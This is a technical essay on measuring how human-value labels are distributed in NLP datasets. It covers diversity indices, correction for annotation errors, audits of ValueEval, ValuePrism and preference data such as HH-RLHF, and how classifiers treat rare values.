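D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order *q* sets how much the frequent values dominate the result. At q = 0, every value that occurs counts equally, so the result is 19. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is exp(H), or 14.8. At q = 2, it becomes the inverse Simpson index, 1 / Σ pᵢ², which is 12.5. The sum in the denominator is the probability that two labels drawn at random, with replacement, are the same, which is 8.0% here. As *q* grows without limit, only the most frequent value's share matters, and the result approaches 1 / 0.148, or 6.7.

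So the same corpus has 19, 14.8, 12.5 or 6.7 effective values, depending on the order, and a report that gives such a number should also give the order. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) includes a warning that it is "totally unfounded" to expect a diversity index to give a full understanding of a community.

The next table shows how deleting the Humility label, or merging the 19 values into Schwartz's original ten, changes these measures. The merger follows the corpus's own method, which counts Humility under Conformity and Face under Power, and adds up the labels.

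| Measure | 19 values | Humility deleted | Merged into ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest imbalance ratio | 36.0 | 10.5 | 13.9 |
| Mean imbalance ratio | 5.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.915 | 0.927 | 0.912 |
| Effective number, exp(H) | 14.8 of 19 | 14.6 of 18 | 8.2 of 10 |
| Effective number, inverse Simpson | 12.5 of 19 | 12.4 of 18 | 7.3 of 10 |

Deleting Humility lowers the effective number by only 0.2 but raises normalised entropy. A developer targeting normalised entropy could improve the score by deleting the rarest value. Rare values have little effect on entropy because each value contributes −p ln p, which shrinks towards zero as the value becomes rare. Humility contributes less than 1% of the total. Entropy can therefore be high even when one value has almost no examples.

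Merging values has a similar effect. The largest ratio falls from 36 to 14 and entropy hardly changes, but the labels no longer identify the Humility sentences. Two datasets are comparable on these measures only if they use the same list of values.

All the measures except coverage are also relative, so adding data in the same proportions would leave every figure in the table unchanged, even if Humility gained many examples. A dataset's documentation should at least give the number of examples for the rarest value next to any overall balance score.

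### Balanced compared with what?

The measures so far treat equal shares as the ideal. Jensen-Shannon divergence lets a researcher compare the label distribution P with any reference distribution Q. First average the two, M = ½(P + Q), and then calculate how far each is from the average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no labels in common. It stays finite even if a label has no examples, with the zero term counted as zero. It is 0.092 bits between this corpus and a distribution with equal shares for all 19 values. About a fifth of that comes from Humility, so this measure is much more sensitive to a nearly empty label than entropy is.

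Schwartz's theory doesn't imply that people express all 19 values equally often. Equal shares also depend on how finely the theory divides each part of the circle. Universalism has three labels and stimulation has one, so equal shares for the 19 labels would give universalism three times as much text as stimulation. It would be just as equal to give each of the ten original values the same share and split that share among its refined values. Measured against that reference, the same data has a divergence of 0.128 bits, about 40% higher than with equal shares for the 19 labels.

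The best argument for equal counts applies to test sets. If a researcher cares equally about how well a classifier handles each value, using the same number of test sentences per value makes the performance estimates roughly equally precise. This doesn't show that a corpus with other proportions is biased.

If a dataset is supposed to represent what people care about, a second candidate is the priorities that people report in surveys. Lake, Sneddon and Karl (2026, *Political Psychology*) made this comparison for 2,678 political texts in nine languages, apparently a slightly larger version of the same corpus. Security and power were the most salient values in the texts, and tradition and hedonism the least. This pattern did not match the relative importance of personal values in nationally representative samples totaling 156,623 people. A corpus that accurately records political language could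 therefore be a poor measure of what citizens value.

Surveys have their own problem as a reference because they measure how important a value is to people rather than how often they mention it. Someone can care deeply about their family and rarely write about it, and a threat to security may get many mentions because it is news. Survey ratings also have to be converted into shares, and the divergence will depend on how the researcher converts them.

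The third candidate is actual use, meaning the texts that a classifier will read or the conversations that a chatbot will have. This is probably the most relevant reference for most applications, but the particular use has to be specified. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) found Stimulation in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences in the test portion of the corpus. Universalism: concern was 10.2 percentage points more common in manifestos. A dataset that matches one of these genres will not match the other, and neither genre is much like a request to a chatbot for advice about a family festival.

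The corpus isn't a representative sample even of news, as Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) state in *ValuesML*. The leader of each language team picked up to 300 articles that seemed "value-laden" and kept a balance of topics such as energy, health and immigration. This was sensible because expensive experts would otherwise have spent much of their time on articles such as sports results. However, the 0.24% figure for Humility is its share in a selection of political texts, and its share in ordinary news may be quite different.

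A dataset that matches actual use will contain few examples of values that are rare in use. Oversampling can supply enough examples, and weighting can recover the real proportions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that estimates how often users of an online platform see content that breaks its rules. A model scores every item, and the system samples high-scoring items more often, then weights each sampled item to correct for its chance of selection. In production, this raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample 6- to 11-fold, and the weighted estimates still described the whole platform. A team could do the same for humility by training on the enriched sample and using the weights whenever it reports how common the value is.

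### How errors flatten the distribution

All of this assumes that the labels are right. Annotators make two kinds of mistake. They miss a value that is there, or they mark one that isn't. Call the share of true cases they find the sensitivity, *r*, and the share of other texts they mark by mistake the false-positive rate, *f*. If the true share of a value is π, the share they report is

p = rπ + f(1 − π)

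Suppose Humility is present in 0.24% of sentences, and annotators have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. They would correctly mark 0.19% of all sentences and wrongly mark another 1.00%, so the observed share would be 1.2%, five times the true share. In a corpus of this size, that would be about 140 correct labels and 740 false ones, so most of the Humility examples a classifier learned from would have nothing to do with humility.

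With the same error rates, Security: societal would fall from 8.64% to 7.8%. The formula for the policy-violation system gives the point at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

π* = f / (1 − r + f)

Here that share is 0.01 / 0.21, or 4.8%. Annotators overcount every value below this share and undercount every value above it. In the table, the top five values are above it and the other fourteen are below. Annotation errors at these rates would make the dataset look better balanced than it is. If they applied to all 19 values, Humility's imbalance ratio would appear to be 6.6 instead of 36, and the effective number of values would appear to be 16.8 instead of 14.8.

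*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) offers a rough check on whether these rates are realistic. Twelve people each read short Russian texts and picked the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each text. Their choices matched the reference label, which two language models had agreed on, 78.1% of the time, close to the assumed 80%. Each mismatch is also a false mark for one of the nine other values, which gives an average false-positive rate of 2.4%, so the assumed 1% is not pessimistic. However, these people had to choose a value for every text, and annotators who can answer "none" probably make fewer false marks.

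For Humility, the final ValueEval labels must have a lower false-positive rate than the 1% in the example. A 1% rate would make the observed share at least 1%, and it is only 0.24%. The rate is lower partly because two experts annotated 82% of the texts and a more experienced curator settled their disagreements. Before the curator's decisions, agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.486 for the 19 values (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But when both annotators marked nothing, the project treated this as agreement that no value was present, so it had no routine check for values that both had missed. Another 12% of the texts had only one annotator.

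The teams also differed in how often they marked a value. Yeste and Rosso report that 86% of the Hebrew sentences carry a value, compared with 30% of the French and English ones. Some of this may be a real difference between the texts, but a gap that large suggests that the teams had different thresholds for marking a value. On these figures, Hebrew supplies about 10% of the sentences in the corpus but roughly a sixth of those with a value, so the overall label distribution gives extra weight to the values the Hebrew team marked in Hebrew texts.

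Classifiers make the same kinds of error on a larger scale. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 items from a preference dataset by hand, each with one of seven values, and trained a classifier to label several hundred thousand more. The rarest value, which covers justice and rights, made up 3.12% of the hand labels. When people checked 500 of the classifier's labels, 84% were right. If its mistakes were spread evenly across the six wrong values, it would assign justice and rights to about 5.2% of items, and about half of those labels would be wrong. The real mistakes are surely less even, but 84% accuracy still allows large errors in a 3% category.

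### Correcting the counts

If the error rates are known, solving the equation for π gives the true share:

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the Humility example, (1.19% − 1%) / (0.80 − 0.01) gives back 0.24%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. According to that paper, the correction becomes unstable when *r* is close to *f*, meaning the judge barely distinguishes true cases from false ones.

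For rare values, the correction is unreliable even with good annotators, because it subtracts one small number from another that is almost equal. If a validation study put the false-positive rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the observed 1.19% would give an estimate of 0.37% instead of 0.24%. At 1.1% the estimate would be 0.11%, and at 1.2% it would be negative. Estimating a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points would require checking about 38,000 sentences that don't express humility, which is half the corpus.

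Edwards and colleagues give a real example of this. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for test errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. A correction this imprecise is mostly useful as a warning that the original figure is unreliable.

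If sensitivity is 80%, the formula converts the published 0.24% to a true share of 0.30% with no false positives, about 0.18% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.05% with a rate of 0.2%. The imbalance ratio of 36 is therefore uncertain by a large factor, even though the count used to compute it looks exact.

The correction also assumes that error rates are the same everywhere, which can be badly wrong. In their study of classifiers as measuring instruments, Yeste and Rosso compared a classifier's counts with expert labels on 14,569 sentences. The totals depended on the threshold, the probability above which the classifier assigns a label. With the default threshold, the classifier counted 39% too few value mentions, and with the threshold that gave the best classification score, it counted 28% too many. When the researchers chose thresholds so that each value came up at the same rate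 as in a separate annotated sample, the count was within 1% of the experts' total.

They then applied the error-rate correction to the estimated differences between manifestos and news, and the estimates got worse. The correction turned the 10.2-point difference in Universalism: concern into 30.4 points. Among sentences that lacked this value, the classifier wrongly found it in 8.1% of those from manifestos but only 2.8% of those from news, and a single correction for both genres can't account for that gap.

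A better method was to annotate some documents from every group and add the classifier's average error on those documents to its estimate for the group. This detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for plain counts. About 20 annotated documents per group were enough to beat plain counts on those differences. That is far less work than checking 38,000 sentences, but it won't help much with Humility, which might not appear in 20 documents at all.

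### What counts leave out

Two values can have the same number of examples even if one value's examples are much less varied. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of short arguments for or against a conclusion. Its largest source has 7,368 arguments but only 71 different conclusions, or about 104 arguments per conclusion. Another source, a European Union website for public debate, has 1,098 arguments and 431 conclusions. A thousand examples of a value from the largest source might come from ten debates, and a classifier could do well on them by recognising the topics. Counting distinct conclusions or source documents for each value, as well as examples, would reveal this lack of variety.

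Effective numbers have the same limitation. As *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out, they treat all labels as completely different, so the two kinds of security count as two values, just as Tradition and Stimulation do. The paper develops measures that account for similarity, on the principle that diversity should fall as items become more alike. If all the items are identical, the score is 1, however many there are. Applied to the texts within a single label, such a measure could distinguish a thousand varied examples from a thousand near-copies. The result would depend on how the researcher measures similarity between texts, and there is much less agreement about how to do that than about how to count them.

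Labels can also be hard to separate because they occur together. *Dealing with Difficult Minority Labels in Imbalanced Mutilabel Data Sets* (2018) describes a dataset in which one rare label never appears without another rare label. A classifier trained on such data never sees the first label on its own, so it can't learn which features belong to which label. If every sentence about humility were also about tradition, a high count for humility would be misleading for the same reason.

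A related problem arises when a rare label shares its texts with frequent ones, because adding more of those texts adds to the frequent labels too. Charte and colleagues give a measure of this called SCUMBLE. For each text, take the imbalance ratios of the labels it has, and compute

1 − (geometric mean of the ratios) / (arithmetic mean of the ratios)

and then average over all texts. A sentence with one label scores 0. A sentence with both Humility (36) and Security: societal (1) has a geometric mean of 6 and an arithmetic mean of 18.5, so it scores 0.68. Hedonism and Tradition, both rare, score only 0.03 together. In the ValueEval corpus only about 6% of sentences have more than one value, so the average must be below 0.05.

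That low figure is partly due to the instructions. Scharfbillig and colleagues told annotators to look for the dominant value in doubtful cases, and their curators kept several values only where the distinction was unclear. The corpus therefore provides little evidence of how often values really occur together, and it undercounts any value that people tend to express alongside a stronger one. Some pairs still appear together unusually often. When a sentence expresses hedonism, tradition is 2.41 times as likely to appear as chance would predict, although the two values are far apart on Schwartz's circle. Scharfbillig and colleagues attribute this to passages about traditional festivities and national celebrations.

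## How values are distributed in existing datasets

### Corpora built on theories of value

For VALUEFLOW, Kim and colleagues collected texts from six datasets that already had value labels and counted the labelled texts for each theory.

| Dataset | Theory | Labelled entries | Different texts | Entries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism | Rights and duties | 218,000 | 30,000 | 7.3 |
| Social Chemistry | Moral foundations | 107,000 | 57,000 | 1.9 |
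| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | Moral foundations | 61,000 | 10,000 | 6.1 |
| ValueNet | Schwartz values | 21,000 | 17,000 | 1.2 |
| ValueEval (arguments) | Schwartz values | 18,000 | 5,300 | 3.4 |
| Denevil | Moral foundations | 1,500 | 900 | 1.7 |

Entries outnumber texts because a text with several labels counts several times. In the Reddit corpus, marks from different annotators probably count separately too.

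Only 39,000 of the roughly 427,000 entries (9%) have Schwartz labels. Another 40% have labels from Moral Foundations Theory, which covers only moral concerns, and the rest come from ValuePrism, where more than half of the entries are rights or duties. So there is much less labelled text about ambition, pleasure or novelty than about right and wrong, whatever the balance within each dataset. The newer ValueEval corpus of news and manifesto sentences narrows the gap, with about 43,000 Schwartz labels across 74,231 sentences. Labels are also uneven within the moral corpora. For example, three of the foundations are much rarer than the others in Trager and colleagues' Reddit corpus.

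The ValueEval row refers to an older dataset of short arguments, not to the sentences. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had three crowdworkers check each of its 9,324 arguments for 54 values, grouped into 20 categories. Kim and colleagues apparently used only the 5,393 arguments in the training portion. These have about 3.4 labels each, while the newer sentences average 1.13, even excluding those with no value. Arguments probably express more values than sentences from a news report, but the instructions also matter. An annotator who has to consider 54 values one by one will notice minor ones that an annotator looking for the dominant value would skip.

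The average value did not become more common when the dataset grew from 5,270 arguments in an earlier version to 9,324. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tested a baseline that assigns every value to every argument, so its precision for a value equals the share of arguments labeled with that value. The baseline did worse on the larger version.

In ValueNet, the number of examples per value depends partly on a keyword search. To build the dataset, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) searched Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday situations and social norms, for words linked to each of Schwartz's ten original values. Some keywords came from Schwartz's definitions, and others were associated words or close neighbours in a word embedding. Values whose keywords are common in stories about friends and families therefore get many examples, and benevolence has the most.

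Crowdworkers then judged whether each situation was good for the value, bad for it or unrelated to it. Situations with any of these three labels count as examples for that value, so many benevolence examples may be unrelated to benevolence. Qiu and colleagues also dropped every situation on which fewer than three of four workers agreed, which leaves fewer examples for values that people tend to disagree about. They later released a balanced version with some of the negative and unrelated benevolence examples removed.

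ValuePrism's labels are free text, not choices from a fixed list. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write the relevant values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations.

| Type | Entries | Different wordings | Entries per wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 23 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 6 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 11 |

With free-text labels, no value is left out because someone forgot to list it, but rare values are hard to count. For example, "Duty of honesty", "Duty to be honest", "Duty to be truthful" and "Duty to tell the truth" are separate entries, so the count for any one of them understates how common honesty is.

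Sorensen and colleagues grouped similar entries, and the largest groups concern promoting welfare (177), ensuring safety (158) and respecting autonomy (87). These numbers seem to be counts of different wordings rather than uses. Family comes fourth and property rights sixth, and none of the top ten groups is about tradition, achievement or pleasure.

The choice of situations explains some of this imbalance. They came from people who typed actions into the public demo of Delphi, an AI system that gives moral judgements. Of these situations, 732 are about stealing bread to relieve hunger, nine times as many as in the next largest group. They are bound to add many labels for property rights and very few for humility.

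It is unclear how many values GPT-4 missed. When Sorensen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to add missing values, rights or duties, the crowdworkers suggested something only 0.35% of the time. But when the researchers asked a more diverse group of about 600 people whether the entries left out their own perspective, people said yes 30% of the time. Many of them didn't say what was missing, so 30% is probably too high, but the 0.35% figure may be low mostly because crowdworkers don't like filling in optional boxes.

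### The Value Imprint audit

Preference datasets have no value labels, so Obi and colleagues began their audit by making a list of values. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value" and narrowed 2,326 articles to 120 that bear on AI. They labeled each article with its main value and grouped these values into seven categories.

Five researchers labelled 6,501 items sampled at random from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two answers. They gave each item only the value that seemed dominant.

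| Category | Examples of what it includes | Items | Share | Imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Information for immediate practical use | 2,403 | 37.0% | 1.0 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Understanding, skill, creativity | 1,999 | 30.7% | 1.2 |
| Duty and accountability | Obeying the law, privacy, avoiding harm | 619 | 9.5% | 3.9 |
| Civility and tolerance | Courtesy, humility, patience | 495 | 7.6% | 4.9 |
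| Empathy and helpfulness | Kindness, generosity, compassion | 396 | 6.1% | 6.1 |
| Well-being and peace | Health, pleasure, security | 386 | 5.9% | 6.2 |
| Justice and rights | Fairness, equality, autonomy | 203 | 3.1% | 11.8 |

To check their agreement, all five researchers labelled the same 200 items and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. This is far above the 0.486 for the ValueEval sentences, though seven categories are easier to apply than 19. The check is weak for rare categories because, if 3.1% of items concern justice and rights, the 200 items would include only about six of them.

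The labels often describe what the user wants rather than the values in the answer. For example, an item in which a user asks where to get a flu vaccine is labeled as information seeking. The labels also don't record whether an answer supports the value. In one item, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the answer is to redefine the word "woman". Obi and colleagues count this item under civility and tolerance, and note with concern that the answer was the preferred one. The 203 items on justice and rights could likewise include answers that violate someone's rights.

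Obi and colleagues used 80% of the hand labels to train a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, giving extra weight to the rare categories. They then used it to label all 338,704 answers in HH-RLHF, as well as the answers in two other datasets, WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4. In WebGPT Comparisons, an OpenAI model with web access answers questions. Alpaca GPT-4 has a single GPT-4 answer for each instruction, so it isn't really preference data.

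| | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected | Alpaca GPT-4 | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 169,352 | 169,352 | 52,002 | 19,578 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 66.56% | 78.17% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 26.45% | 5.67% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Items on justice and rights (approx.) | 2,980 | 2,980 | 88 | 8 |
| Largest imbalance ratio (approx.) | 19 | 19 | 390 | 2,000 |
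| Effective number, inverse Simpson | 3.4–4.1 of 7 | 3.4–4.1 of 7 | 1.9 of 7 | 1.6 of 7 |

The last three rows are calculated from the published shares. The effective numbers for HH-RLHF are ranges because they depend on how the remaining items divide among the other four categories.

By this measure, WebGPT is not much more diverse than a dataset with a single value. This is less of a concern because its purpose is to train a model to answer questions, and a question about volcanoes, for example, is unlikely to express a concern for justice.

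The exact shares are less certain than they look. The researchers put 3.12% of their 6,501-item HH-RLHF sample under justice and rights, but the classifier put only 1.76% of the whole dataset there. Sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the classifier probably misses many such items. If it also missed half of them in WebGPT, the true share there would still be under 0.1%. But it might miss more than half, because it learned the category from HH-RLHF conversations, such as one about buying a slave, that are quite different from a WebGPT question about the history of voting rights. The researchers themselves might have labeled that question as knowledge.

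The preferred and rejected answers in HH-RLHF have almost the same distribution of values. The value gap, which is the difference in a category's share between preferred and rejected answers, is at most 0.13 percentage points for the three categories in the table. Values may still have affected people's choices, because the classifier could have missed differences between the answers. It labelled each answer together with the prompt, which is the same for both answers in a pair. Its input was also limited to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so in a long conversation the input may not have included the answers that people were comparing.

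### Fifteen values in four preference datasets

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) pooled HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer 2. They looked for values only in the assistant's messages, using a language model, Mistral-Instruct, to name the values in each message in one to four words.

Arora and colleagues chose 15 values to train models to express. Each value had to appear in at least 500 pairs in which one answer expressed it and the other didn't. It also had to be a social, protective or personal value, which excluded practical and epistemic ones such as clarity and accuracy. From the values that qualified, they picked the 15 by hand and deliberately included some undesirable ones, such as deception. These are therefore not the 15 most common values, and the absence of tradition from the list doesn't show that it is rare.

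| Value | Pairs | Preferred answer has the value | Extraction precision | Pairs × precision (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 47% | 38% | 25,300 |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 45% | 84% | 26,400 |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 51% | 73% | 22,500 |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 46% | 54% | 8,500 |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 51% | 69% | 8,600 |
| Personalization | 11,598 | 51% | 82% | 9,500 |
| Engagement | 8,899 | 50% | 83% | 7,400 |
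| Legality | 8,543 | 52% | 94% | 8,000 |
| Privacy | 6,425 | 49% | 77% | 4,900 |
| Open-mindedness | 5,826 | 51% | 78% | 4,500 |
| Humor | 5,211 | 46% | 80% | 4,200 |
| Justice | 3,590 | 52% | 79% | 2,800 |
| Discretion | 2,628 | 45% | 63% | 1,700 |
| Deception | 1,780 | 38% | 97% | 1,700 |
| Violence | 637 | 36% | 99% | 630 |

Because these counts leave out pairs in which both answers express the value, they understate any value that most answers share.

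Extraction precision is the share of the model's labels that people confirmed. For each value, Arora and colleagues sampled 100 answers that the model had labelled with it. Three people chose from that value and three others for each answer, and a label counted as confirmed if at least one of them chose it. Even under this lenient rule, people confirmed only 38% of the empathy labels, compared with 99% of the violence labels.

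Either the model labels empathy where there is none, or people don't notice it. Arora and colleagues favour the second explanation. They think people expect empathy from any chatbot and label it only when an answer is unusually kind. If so, the two sets of labels reflect different definitions of empathy, and neither count is simply wrong.

The last column of the table shows each count multiplied by its precision, assuming the people's judgements are correct. Honesty then overtakes empathy, and the largest imbalance ratio falls from 104 to 42. This correction is rough because it assumes that the model is as precise on rejected answers as on the preferred ones that people checked, and it can't add answers in which the model missed a value.

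These counts also show the value gap better than the HH-RLHF audit does. The preferences in UltraFeedback are GPT-4's, and the others are people's. When only one answer in a pair expressed fairness, it was preferred 51% of the time, and for privacy the figure is 49%. With this many pairs, neither figure is clearly different from an even split. Either value may still have determined some individual choices, with the effects cancelling out overall.

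An answer that expressed violence or deception usually lost to one that didn't. Surprisingly, the honest answer also lost slightly more often than it won. The instructions for the precision check include mentioning the assistant's limitations as an example of honesty. If the model applied a similar definition, an answer like "I'm an AI and can't do that" would count as honest but might well lose to a more useful one.

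### Values in real conversations

A dataset's distribution matters partly because of how it compares with actual use. The best evidence on actual use comes from *Values in the Wild* (2025), in which Huang, Durmus and colleagues studied a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 conversations in which the answer depended on judgement rather than mainly on facts, and had Claude name the values its responses expressed.

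"Values in the Wild" found 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These five account for nearly 24% of all mentions.

Three quarters of the values, roughly 2,480, each occur less than 0.04% of the time. If that is a share of conversations, as the other percentages are, each of these values appears in at most about 120 conversations. In that case, helpfulness is at least 585 times as common as any of them, and together they make up no more than a quarter of all mentions.

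The length of this tail depends on the method. As in ValuePrism, free wording means that similar values are counted separately, so Huang and colleagues' 3,307 values shrink to 266 when they group the close ones. But their privacy rules removed anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so the rarest values are missing.

Using Claude to label its own values may also bias the labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to see helpfulness, though human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels they checked. Most of the sampled conversations are with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results may not apply to newer models.

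The values users stated were spread more evenly than Claude's. The most common, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8% of conversations. Huang and colleagues counted a user's values only if the user stated them, but also inferred Claude's values from its choices, so the two distributions aren't directly comparable.

The preference data broadly resembles this sample of Claude conversations. More than half of the value mentions in the conversations are practical or epistemic, and Obi and colleagues put 68% of their hand-labelled items under information seeking or knowledge. Neither fairness nor privacy is among Claude's ten most common values. A preference dataset with few examples of justice may therefore accurately reflect what people ask chatbots about, even if it is a poor source for learning about justice.

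### How fairness can be both prominent and rare

The ranking of fairness depends heavily on who does the counting. Fairness and privacy are among the most common labels in safety datasets, but justice and rights came last in every dataset that Obi and colleagues audited.

| Dataset | Closest label to fairness | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| ValueEval sentences | Universalism: concern | 5th of 19 |
| ValuePrism | Treating others with respect, equality and fairness | 10th largest group |
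| Four preference datasets, pooled | Fairness | 5th of 15 |
| Four preference datasets, pooled | Justice | 12th of 15 |
| HH-RLHF, hand labels | Justice and rights | 7th of 7 |

How often a value appears in a dataset depends partly on the texts it contains. Safety datasets start from questions that people wrote to provoke bad answers, so discrimination comes up often. About 8% of the training examples in BeaverTails fall under the category "discrimination, stereotype and injustice". HH-RLHF also contains provocative questions, but they are mixed with a great many requests for recipes, explanations and advice.

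The audit's categories also separate examples that safety researchers would group together. Obi and colleagues list privacy under duty but also mention it when describing the justice results. A refusal to help rob a dentist also counts as duty, and a refusal to compare Latinos to animals counts as civility, though that request would fall under discrimination in most safety datasets. Duty, civility and justice together make up 20% of the hand labels. If they were merged into a single safety category, it would be the third largest of five and would not seem rare.

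Allowing only one value per item further lowers the count for justice and rights. A question about tenants' rights is also a request for information, so the annotator has to choose between the two. Without the two information categories, justice and rights would still be the smallest category, at 9.7% of the remaining items, but the largest imbalance ratio would fall from 11.8 to 3.0. Arora and colleagues allowed several values per answer and left out practical and epistemic ones, which helps explain why fairness ranks so much higher in their counts. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that a different taxonomy could lead to a different reading of the same data.

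Violence is the largest harm category in BeaverTails but the rarest of Arora's 15 values. The harm category includes any answer that helps with a crime, while the value label applies only if the answer itself seems to promote violence.

A value that makes up a small share of a large dataset can still have many examples. Justice and rights account for only 1.76% of the answers in HH-RLHF, but that is nearly 6,000 answers, whereas only about 180 of the ValueEval sentences express humility. A researcher who wanted to study justice could find plenty of material in HH-RLHF, but would have to label it first.

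These counts partly support Hu and colleagues' claim that existing datasets centre on AI safety and lack broader values. The claim fits the labels in safety datasets well, but not the content of the audited preference data, where the dominant categories are knowledge and practical information. These categories are neither safety principles nor the cultural values Hu and colleagues have in mind.

The audits don't show whether preference data lacks those cultural values, because they mostly didn't measure them. Neither Obi's seven categories nor Arora's 15 values include tradition or novelty. Huang and colleagues, who had no fixed list, found filial piety, but only among the many rare values. Obi's scheme would probably classify both the advice to go home for the family festival and the advice to take the trip as information seeking, since the user has a practical decision to make.

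## What a value classifier learns from unbalanced labels

ValueEval has roughly 180 sentences that express Humility, and about 107 of them are in the training portion. A classifier has to learn to recognize Humility from those, while it gets about 4,000 examples of Security: societal. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso trained a standard classifier on this corpus.

The classifier has an encoder, DeBERTa-v3-base, that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a final layer that holds a list of weights for each of the 19 values. Combining a sentence's numbers with a value's weights gives that value's score, z, called a logit. The function σ turns the logit into a probability, p.

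### How training treats a rare value

For each sentence and each value, the label y is 1 if annotators marked the value and 0 if they didn't. Binary cross-entropy measures how far the probability is from the label:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Training changes the weights in whichever direction reduces L. The slope of L with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives the gradient for the logit:

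∂L/∂z = p − y

A sentence that expresses the value therefore pushes the logit up by 1 − p, and a sentence that doesn't express it pushes the logit down by p.

Suppose every probability starts near 0.5. Each of the 44,758 training sentences then pushes the Humility logit equally hard, but about 44,650 push it down and only 107 push it up, a ratio of 417 to 1. The logit drops quickly, and as it drops, each sentence without the Humility label pushes less and each sentence with it pushes more, until the upward and downward pushes balance. For a model that gives every sentence the same probability, this happens at p = 0.24%, or a logit of about −6.

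So the unequal influence of positive and negative labels is temporary, and the classifier ends up with the correct baseline. With no information about a sentence, it should give Humility a probability of 0.24%. The lasting problems come from how few examples there are of rare values like Humility.

Unbalanced labels affect the timing of updates. Yeste and Rosso's classifier updates its weights after each batch of 16 sentences. A Humility sentence appears about once every 26 batches, while an average batch has 1.4 sentences labeled Security: societal. The 96% of batches without a Humility sentence can only push the Humility logit down.

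The values also share an encoder, so frequent values have more influence over which features of a sentence the encoder picks up. At the balance point, the upward pushes for Security: societal add up to about 34 times those for Humility. The 107 Humility sentences can also easily share something by chance, such as a topic or a politician's name, and the classifier may learn that instead of humility.

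### Thresholds, recall and F1

By default, a classifier assigns a value if its probability is above 0.5. The prior odds of Humility are 1 to 417, so a sentence passes this threshold only if its wording is more than 417 times as common in Humility sentences as in others. For Security: societal, about 10 times is enough. Wording that is 100 times as common gives a probability of 91% for Security: societal but only 19% for Humility, so the classifier misses the Humility sentence. At the default threshold, a rare value therefore tends to have low recall (the share of its true cases that the classifier finds), even if the probabilities are accurate.

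Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (labels assigned + true labels)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all 19 values, so Humility counts for 5.3% of it. Micro-F1 is a single score calculated from the decisions for all values pooled together. Humility has 30 of the roughly 8,400 true labels in the test portion, so it hardly affects micro-F1.

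The formula also gives the best threshold. Assigning a label to a sentence with probability p adds, on average, 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. If the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 that the classifier can reach. For a value with a best F1 of 0.18, the best threshold is 0.09, far below the default.

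F1 is lower for rare values even when a classifier detects them just as well as frequent ones. The next table shows a hypothetical detector that finds half of the true cases of each value and wrongly marks 2% of the sentences that don't express it.

| | Humility | Security: societal |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences with the value | 30 | 1,151 |
| Correct labels | 15 | 576 |
| False labels | 291 | 268 |
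| Precision | 5% | 68% |
| F1 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Some of the gap between frequent and rare values in published scores must come from this arithmetic and not from worse learning.

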